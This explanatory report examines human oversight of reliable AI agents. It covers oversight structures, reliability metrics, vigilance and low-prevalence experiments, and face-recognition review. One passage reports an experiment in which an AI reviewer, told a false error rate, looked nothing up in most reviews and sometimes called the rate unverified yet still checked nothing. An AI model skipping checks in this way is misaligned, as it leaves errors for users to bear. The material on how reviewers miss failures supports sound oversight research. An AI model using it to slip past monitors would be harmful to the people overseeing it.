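# Human oversight of highly reliable AI agents

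## What oversight structures are, and two views of how reliability changes them

Human oversight of an AI system means people watching the system and stepping in when it causes harm or is about to. The need for it is greater with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. An agent in a shop's customer service might read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and write to the customer, all from one instruction. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as working in a loop in which the model plans a step, carries it out with the tools the surrounding software offers, observes the outcome and starts again. Each pass can delete a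 file or move money, so an error may cause damage before anyone reads the agent's final answer.

An agent's reliability is the share of cases or actions in which it does what it should, in the conditions where people use it. Reid and colleagues describe capability as success under given conditions and reliability as success that holds up across repeated trials. Solving a hard problem once therefore shows that an agent is capable but doesn't show whether it is reliable.

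An oversight structure sets out who checks an AI agent, when, on which cases and with what power to stop it. Someone has to decide these things however reliable the agent is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to appoint particular people, train them and give them a place in its procedures. The paper judges oversight's effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the mere presence of a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

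### Five structures

Oversight structures differ mainly in when the person acts and on what share of cases. Five basic forms recur.

| Structure | When the person acts | Cases the person sees | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action (human-in-the-loop) | Before the action takes effect | All | The action does not happen |
| Watching with power to interrupt (human-on-the-loop) | While the system runs | All, in principle | The action goes ahead |
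| Escalation | When the system, or a check on it, passes on a case | A selected few | The selected case waits; the rest go ahead |
| After-the-fact audit | After the action has taken effect | All or a sample | The action stands, and the fault behind it remains |
| Human command | Before the system runs, and at intervals afterwards | Totals and trends, few single cases | The system keeps running within its existing limits |

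The clearest distinction is between approving a system's actions and watching them. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the approver to a gate that everything must pass through, and the watcher to a switch that can divert a process that otherwise runs by itself. The two roles are adjacent on an influential scale of automation from 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux consider this a change in the kind of role the person has. If the person doesn't respond, a level 5 system stops, while a level 6 system carries out all its planned actions.

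*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as the oversight arrangement that gives the most control over each action but takes the most time, and says it decays into rubber-stamping when cases arrive quickly. How much control it gives also depends on what the person approves. Someone who approves an agent's plan to refund a customer can't see whether the agent later enters the wrong amount. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) raises this limit for the approval of high-level plans in general.

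Watching works only where harm develops slowly enough for a person to react. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct it. A person can still set its sensitivity beforehand, which counts as human command.

Under escalation, people review only selected cases. Reid and colleagues propose letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people those that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or low-confidence. This depends on selecting the right cases. The EDPS says people often wrongly assume that a system will hand over unusual cases, when it may register high uncertainty and continue if nobody built a handover mechanism. Confident errors are worse, because a rule based on confidence doesn't escalate them.

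An after-the-fact audit comes too late to affect the action under review and can only improve later ones, for instance when the reviewer changes the system's settings or has it retrained. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes an example of this kind of oversight, in a three-month study of a system that people reviewed periodically. If an office holds back a day's decisions until after an evening check, Baum and Laux class the check with live watching despite the delay, because a person can still stop a decision before it takes effect.

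Under human command, people oversee the system as a whole. They decide whether and where to use it, within what limits, and when to switch it off. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI used the name "human-in-command" for the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including the choice not to use it; *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats the wording. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a similar arrangement "over the loop" and says that it can handle any volume of cases but reveals harm to individuals late. The same work recommends combining the structures according to what is at stake, with human command for the decision to adopt a system, watching for daily operation, and approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

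*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the "loop" in these names to several origins. Aviation contributed the idea of an operator who must prevent unintended harm, along with the concern about people who fall "out of the loop". NASA lecture slides use that phrase for people's poor response when automation unexpectedly fails. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human in the loop is the person who authorises a consequential act. In machine learning, the term may refer to an annotator who labels the examples on which a model's predictions are least certain, which has little to do with oversight. These different meanings still cause confusion, and a person can be "in the loop" on paper without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux do not consider someone an overseer if they click "approve" on every decision without judging any of them.

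### What an average success rate leaves out

Two agents with the same average reliability can need very different oversight. If both succeed on 90% of attempts, one might always succeed on nine kinds of task and always fail on the tenth, while the other fails one attempt in ten on every kind. A supervisor can keep the first agent away from the task it cannot do and leave it largely alone, but the second could fail on any task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference as consistency, by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and averaging the results over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64.

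They also measured robustness (whether performance holds when a tool fails or a user rephrases the request) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability, by their measures, rose only a little.

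A system's predictability affects how many cases must be escalated to people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy, working alone, differed by 0.3 points. For both to reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other. Such a gap can arise when one system's confidence scores separate good results from bad ones more sharply, so reviewers can find the errors by checking fewer cases.

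Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. Their separate safety measure multiplies the probability that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its breaches, and subtracts the product from 1. In the customer-service tests, the most common breach was a wrong charge or refund. Severe breaches were rare, but may not have been rare enough. The paper notes that the US aviation regulator sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

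A success rate from ordinary use also doesn't predict how an agent behaves under attack. Rabanser and colleagues measure natural variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks. An attacker can search for the one input in 100,000 that makes the agent fail and send it repeatedly, making a rare failure frequent.

Copies of one agent also share its faults. A hundred copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a hundred clerks would mostly make different ones. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Shared errors weaken any plan in which one AI system checks another.

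### Two views of a reliable agent

One view holds that oversight should loosen as a system shows that it is reliable. Time spent approving good actions is time taken from the doubtful ones, and many practitioners already expect to stop spending it. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all of them described approval by a person as the current default, and many expected a move to watching. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and would then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. (Reliability does not decide every case. Another of the systems in the study was for defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.)

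Human reviewers can also make a good system worse by overruling correct outputs. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a growing body of research in which humans and AI together often perform worse than the AI alone.

Careful versions of this view come with conditions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial into regular use, with stricter requirements where no person reviews the output. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They also warn that good scores alone are not sufficient grounds for deployment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight under the EU's AI Act should be proportional to a system's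 risks, autonomy and context, which can justify less oversight for a harmless system and more for an independent one.

On the opposing view, an agent that rarely fails is harder to oversee, so its oversight needs more careful design even if it takes fewer hours. A person who approves hundreds of harmless actions in a row stops reading them closely (approval fatigue) and may accept the machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias). The remaining errors are subtler, because developers have already removed the obvious ones. Overseers have few failures to learn from, and when they no longer do the work themselves, they lose the skills they need to judge it or take over. Organisations also give a trusted agent more tasks, with higher stakes.

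Mitchell and colleagues make this argument most strongly, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer", and trace it to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The ergonomics paper *To automate or not to automate* reaches a conclusion that conflicts with loosening oversight gradually. Under its "cliff-edge" principle, designers hold back the technology and keep the person in control until automation can take over the task completely.

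Both sides agree that fewer failures are better, but they disagree about how reliability affects the people who check an agent's work and how much more work the agent is given once it has proved reliable.

### Failure rate, catch rate and volume

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of a system's errors that the reviewer, human or automated, detects. If an agent takes N actions, a share p of them is harmful, and the catch rate is c, then N × p × (1 − c) harmful actions get through. The rates below are hypothetical.

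| Actions | Harmful actions | Catch rate | Caught | Get through | Actions reviewed per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 (1 in 100) | 50% | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 10 (1 in 10,000) | 10% | 1 | 9 | 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 (1 in 10,000) | 10% | 100 | 900 | 100,000 |

Over 100,000 actions, the better agent's reviewers are five times worse at catching harmful actions, but the number that get through is still more than fifty times lower. Without reviewers, ten harmful actions would get through instead of nine. A harmful action that gets through is a false negative, and a harmless action blocked by mistake is a false positive. If the reviewers also block one in a thousand harmless actions, they stop about 100 harmless actions to prevent one harmful one, which makes the case for loosening oversight look strong.

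With a hundred times the volume, the same agent and reviewers let 900 harmful actions through, more than the unreliable agent did at the original volume. Their total passes the unreliable agent's at about 56 times the original volume. A catch rate of 50% would now prevent another 400 harmful actions, compared with four at the original volume. Restoring that rate by human effort alone would be difficult, because reviewing ten million actions at 30 seconds each takes about 83,000 hours. Whether 900 counts as a deterioration depends on who would otherwise have done the extra work. The old agent and its more alert reviewers would have let 50,000 harmful actions through over the same ten million.

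The count gives every failure equal weight, but failures seldom do equal harm. If each remaining failure does a hundred times as much harm as one of the old ones, nine remaining failures do more harm than 500 old ones.

Operators also need to know these rates, which become harder to measure as failures become rarer. If failures are independent, an operator needs about 300 consecutive actions without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. For 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 actions, and someone has to have judged every one of them correctly. The catch rate is even harder to measure, because the operator sees the harmful actions that reviewers caught but can't count the ones they missed. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known failures among the actions that reviewers see and recording how many they catch. This measures the catch rate directly, but only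 for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

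## Experiments on people monitoring reliable machines

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when a machine fails, and so can count the failures that people miss. Psychologists have done this for more than seventy years, with tasks such as monitoring simulated cockpits and searching X-ray images of luggage. Most participants watched simple automation or searched pictures, so the results apply to AI agents only by analogy. The experiments generally show that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. Researchers disagree about why this happens and about whether the people who miss failures are doing anything wrong.

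### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why a well-automated system is hard to supervise. Its main examples are industrial plants, where a computer keeps a process stable and a control-room operator steps in when something goes wrong.

She begins with the designer, who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. This usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails, whether or not people are good at either.

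Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also need to know the current state of the process, and someone who has to intervene suddenly has no time to prepare. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

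Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A good control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

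Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, so the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve decisions it was too poor to make.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warns that later generations of supervisors would lack the experience that the first generation gained by doing the work themselves. She argues from earlier findings rather than a new experiment. Experiments can directly test two of her premises: that people stop noticing a reliable machine's failures, and that they lose the skills to take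 over.

### Attention to a machine that seldom fails

Attention can decline much sooner than half an hour if the task is demanding. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, reports declines after five to ten minutes of such work. In a study of airport checkpoint screeners, the share of prohibited items they found fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. Breaks generally restore performance.

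People monitoring a machine get tired, but they also adjust to how that particular machine behaves. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

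After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the changing one. The constant condition included both reliability levels, so the difference shows an effect of steadiness, not of high reliability as such. In a second experiment, participants who only had to monitor caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. People could evidently see the failures, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. An employee who supervises an agent while doing another job is in a situation closer to that of the first experiment.

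In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used failure rates closer to those of real equipment. Participants flew by hand while monitoring simulated aircraft displays, and one test measured whether they noticed a single failure in three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and detected fewer failures. Their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and it was worse when the monitoring was more mentally demanding.

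Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, describes two studies of the same design. Participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored less well overall. This does not establish that trust caused the misses, since reliability could have raised trust and reduced checking separately. A test with one failure per person is also a coarse measure, because it records only whether each participant caught that failure. It is still closer to supervising a very reliable agent than an experiment with a failure every few minutes.

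How well people monitor a machine also depends on how much of the work it does. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey compared different degrees of automation, from systems that only filter information to systems that choose and carry out actions. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also made people worse at handling failures and less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely once a system went from analysing information to selecting actions, and AI agents both select actions and carry them out.

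### Missing rare targets

Separate experiments on visual search vary how often a target appears. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. For someone overseeing an AI agent, the rare target is a harmful action among thousands of harmless ones.

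Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the same cancers during normal screening, which is strong evidence that rarity itself caused misses.

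*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. A person with poor sensitivity can't tell targets from harmless items, while a person with a cautious criterion demands more evidence before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people's criterion became more cautious by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

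The true shift is probably somewhat smaller. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests publication bias, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Few of the studies made targets rarer than 1 in 100, whereas a reliable agent might fail once in 10,000 actions. The best evidence for much rarer targets comes from a phone game about airport screening. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports that, across millions of trials of the game, players' detection of the rarest items was "disturbingly poor".

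Some experiments find no effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Research since 2020 suggests that feedback is one reason results differ. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells in which the effect appeared only when participants were told after each answer whether they were right. Across the meta-analysis, such feedback was associated with a further shift of about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so it may teach people to expect no target.

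Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the problem for reviewers who rarely find out whether they were right. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they start to count borderline items as targets. An agent's reviewer could likewise block more harmless actions as harmful ones become rare.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the thoughts of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to people thinking about something else. If they are right, telling reviewers to be less cautious would recover only some of the misses.

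### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler partly tested Bainbridge's claim about skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they reported little practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

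The physical side of this result is better than Bainbridge predicted, while the mental side supports her. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. With 16 pilots and a correlation, the study can't show that wandering caused the loss, but it suggests that supervisors keep their skills partly by following what the machine does. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work needs mostly mental skills, the kind that the pilots had lost. (Researchers have since looked for a similar loss among endoscopists who work with AI.)

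Bainbridge thought that operators were aware of the risk. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. Being able to take over gave operators confidence and status, and they could not practise this if their job was only to monitor.

### When skipping a check is rational

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacency". A person with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and it makes sense to look least often at a source that almost never fails. Even with the best possible schedule of checks, they will sometimes miss a failure, so a miss doesn't prove negligence. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal observer would check and show that the participant checked less often.

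On average, a check saves p × c × L, where p is the failure rate, c is the share of failures the check catches, and L is the loss from a failure that gets through. The check is worth doing only if it saves more than it costs. For example, a check that takes 30 seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs 50 cents.

| Failure rate | Catch rate | Loss per failure | Average saving per check | Does a 50-cent check pay? |
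|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | $1,000 | $5.00 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $0.05 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $1,000 | $0.01 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | $100,000 | $1.00 | Yes |

With a loss of $1,000 and a catch rate of 50%, the check costs more than it saves once the agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions. A reviewer who then stops reading is acting sensibly. With a loss of $100,000, the check saves more than it costs even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a catch rate of 10%, so whether to keep it depends on more than the agent's reliability.

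This objection fits much of the evidence. Participants who steered an aircraft while monitoring had to neglect one task to check the other, unlike those who only monitored. People who grow less watchful with experience may have correctly learned that failures are rare.

When targets are rare in visual search, reviewers require stronger evidence before reporting one. This is the right response if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but not if a miss is far worse. Suppose that harmful and harmless images produce impressions of suspicion that follow two bell curves of the same width, with their centres two standard deviations apart. If half the images are harmful, a reviewer makes the fewest errors by setting the threshold halfway between the centres, which misses 16% of the harmful images. If only 1% are harmful, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is much higher and misses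 90% of them. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is the halfway point even when only 1% of the images are harmful.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

A choice that is rational for the reviewer may still be bad for the organisation or its customers, because the reviewer spends time and effort on each check while someone else usually bears the loss from a missed failure. Applying the rule also requires knowing the failure rate. A reviewer would need about 3,000 correctly judged actions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the break-even point of 1 in 1,000.

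*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) extends the rule to a reviewer who chooses how long to check each draft. In its example, finding an error takes 5 minutes of checking on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if the error rate q is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, total time is lowest when the reviewer checks each draft for 5 × ln(q ÷ 0.0085) minutes. That is about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error.

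In this model, making the AI ten times more reliable speeds up the work but does not reduce the errors left in it, because the reviewer cuts back on checking until the gain in quality is gone. Quality improves only once the AI is good enough not to need checking. The exact result assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with checking time. With other detection curves, the share of errors that escape changes somewhat. At high error rates, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft in total, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses only 7.

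Lijo tested part of this logic on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs written by another Claude model, each with nine financial figures from three companies, against the companies' official filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Under the reviewer's instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

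When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked roughly as the rule recommends. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every line in all of them. Partial checks were rare, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

He then gave the model 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, but told it the rate was 3%. At 3%, the expected loss from not checking is 18 minutes, less than a full check takes, and the model looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true rate. By the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to a loss of 135 minutes from missed errors. Warning the model to treat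 the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. It missed errors because it had decided not to look. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but this one still missed errors for the reason Moray and Inagaki describe. The experiment shows that a reviewer can follow the rule and still do badly if it is given an outdated or inflated figure for the agent's reliability. The experiment used one model, with the costs written into its instructions, and doesn't show how people would respond.

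### Planted test cases and other remedies

If people miss targets because they seldom see any, an organisation can show them more. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of guns or explosives to the X-ray images of real bags. According to the US screening agency's page *Threat Image Projection*, the agency uses it daily to keep officers attentive, assess individuals and shape their training. A screener who spots the fake threat learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

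*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, which gave no feedback. The researchers added 50 planted trials with feedback, either scattered through the session with a T in every one, or grouped in one block with a T in half of them.

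Both arrangements helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students searched for an average of 2.99 seconds before answering that there was no target, compared with 2.76 seconds without planted trials.

The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planted trials helped most with whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that planted cases drew students' eyes towards items with similar features but did not make them inspect more items. The planted trials seem to have worked by making targets appear more common. Feedback did not produce the benefit. For AI agents, these results suggest that planting fake data leaks would mainly make reviewers better at finding data leaks.

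Earlier results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that screening with inserted test cases found no more targets than having two people screen each case. In simulated video surveillance, participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that repeated events lowered the error rate.

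Becker and colleagues list other attempts that failed to reduce the effect, including using eye tracking to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at, splitting images into two halves, and making people wait before answering. Evidence on whether having two people search helps is inconsistent. The effect disappeared when participants had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. But this method produces a suspect item in every image, and the effect came back when researchers added a second question about whether that item was actually the target.

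False feedback can also make people more willing to report a target. In some experiments, researchers did this by telling people they had missed targets that were never there. Caruso and colleagues note that exaggerated reports of misses in a simulated mammography task made people too ready to report cancer. An organisation using this method would also have to deceive its own reviewers.

In 1983, Bainbridge considered adding artificial signals but warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport threat images largely avoid this problem, since the fake gun appears in the passenger's bag and doesn't make screeners doubt the X-ray machine. Planting errors in an AI agent's own work is closer to what she warned against, because a reviewer who doesn't learn which errors were planted will think the agent less reliable than it is.

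Her own proposals relied less on operators' attention. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, the system should shut itself down when something goes wrong. If it must keep running, operators could control it by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses.

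## Face recognition: reviewing the errors of an accurate system

In the monitoring experiments, people missed failures that they could see when they had no other task. A reliable system's errors may also be harder to see even with full attention. Face recognition allows a direct test of this idea, because an operator can choose how rarely the system makes a false match, and researchers can show people the false matches that remain.

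### How a matching threshold works

A face recognition system turns each photo into a list of numbers describing the face, then compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the system reports a match. Two photos of the same person usually score higher than photos of two different people, but the scores overlap because some strangers look alike and a poor photo can make a person hard to recognise. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but rejects more pairs of photos that show the same person.

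Operators describe a threshold by its false-match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above it. Tightening the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 eliminates 99% of false matches. The remaining 1% are the pairs of strangers that the algorithm scores as most alike. If people judge likeness in roughly the same way, these will also be the hardest false matches for a reviewer to catch.

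Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) predicted this result in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. They thought people would be more useful for correcting wrongly rejected pairs, since a reviewer can easily see when a mask or an injury has caused the algorithm's error.

Searches need stricter thresholds than identity checks. A passport gate compares a traveller with one photo, but a police search may compare a suspect with every photo in a database. At a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of a million photos wrongly matches ten strangers on average.

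### What reviewers caught

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested people on the false matches of four commercial algorithms. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work. At every setting in the study, each algorithm wrongly rejected at most about 1% of true pairs.

Together, the algorithms made about nine million comparisons of passport-style photos of 2,087 people. The researchers sorted the highest-scoring pairs of photos of different people into three ranges, based on how strict a threshold each pair would pass. A pair in the loosest range would pass a 1-in-1,000 threshold but fail a 1-in-10,000 one. For each algorithm, they took the three highest-scoring pairs from each range, leaving out twins, and added three pairs that showed the same person.

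The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, in random order and without a time limit. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the photos showed different people to certain that they showed the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

| False-match rate | False matches that reviewers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
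|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 |

The measure of sensitivity d′ ("d prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of two bell curves, one showing how alike true pairs look to people and the other showing the same for false pairs. Someone who is only guessing scores zero. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true pairs accepted, F is the share of false pairs accepted, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Reviewers accepted 67% of true pairs, so z(H) is 0.44. In the loosest range z(F) is −1.37, which gives a d′ of 1.81.

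Sensitivity fell in this test, unlike in the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers saw pairs from all three ranges mixed together and could not apply a different standard to each range, so the pairs must have been harder. Nine in every 12 pairs in this test were false, but false pairs are rare in a real system, so reviewers there could face both harder pairs and the low-prevalence effect.

Results also differed between algorithms of similar accuracy. In the strictest range, d′ varied from 1.06 to 1.44, which implies that reviewers accepted about 29% of one algorithm's false matches and about 17% of another's. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that organisations choosing an algorithm consider how well people catch its errors. But the evidence for a general difference between algorithms is weak, because each algorithm's result in a range comes from only three face pairs. With about 200 reviewers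 per algorithm, the results for those pairs are precise, but one pair of strangers who look unusually alike could change an algorithm's result. The overall decline in reviewers' performance is better supported, because they accepted more false matches in the strictest range for all four algorithms.

### What review gains and what it costs

Even in the strictest range, untrained reviewers caught about 80% of false matches that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Tightening the threshold also reduces the number of false matches that remain after review. In a million comparisons between different people, a 1-in-1,000 threshold produces 1,000 false matches, and at the study's rates reviewers would accept about 88 of them. A 1-in-100,000 threshold produces ten, and reviewers would accept about two. The reduction is about fortyfold after review, compared with a hundredfold before it.

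The main drawback is that reviewers failed to recognise a third of the true pairs. Suppose a strict system produces 10,000 matches, of which 10 are false. At the study's rates, reviewers would catch about 8 of the 10 false matches but also reject about 3,300 of the 9,990 correct ones. The share of accepted matches that are correct would rise from 99.9% to 99.97%, with more than 400 correct matches rejected for each false one caught. This could be worthwhile at a border if a false match admits an impostor and a rejected traveller only needs a few more minutes with an officer, but it would be hard to justify if each rejection meant a missed flight.

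The example probably overstates how many correct matches reviewers would reject. The true pairs in the study were the lowest-scoring ones above the strictest threshold, so most correct matches would be easier to recognise. Counting "not sure" as a rejection raised the count, and seeing so many false pairs may have led reviewers to expect the photos to show different people. An organisation could send uncertain cases to a specialist. Trained examiners would probably do better on both true and false pairs.

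Other features of the study may make review look better than it is in practice. All the photos were high quality, and the group of 2,087 people contains fewer lookalikes than a national database would. The researchers expect people to do worse on false matches beyond the 1-in-a-million setting, but they did not test this.

Each reviewer also compared only two faces at a time, but a database search may return a list of candidates. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on such lists, which an older algorithm had selected from a large set of passport photos. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, so experience alone may not help much.

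### When reviewers see the verdict

Edakoth and colleagues did not tell reviewers what the algorithm had decided, but reviewers at work often know. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with the verdict of a simulated system on screen. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 95% of the time. Participants averaged 82% alone and 91% with the verdict, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict.

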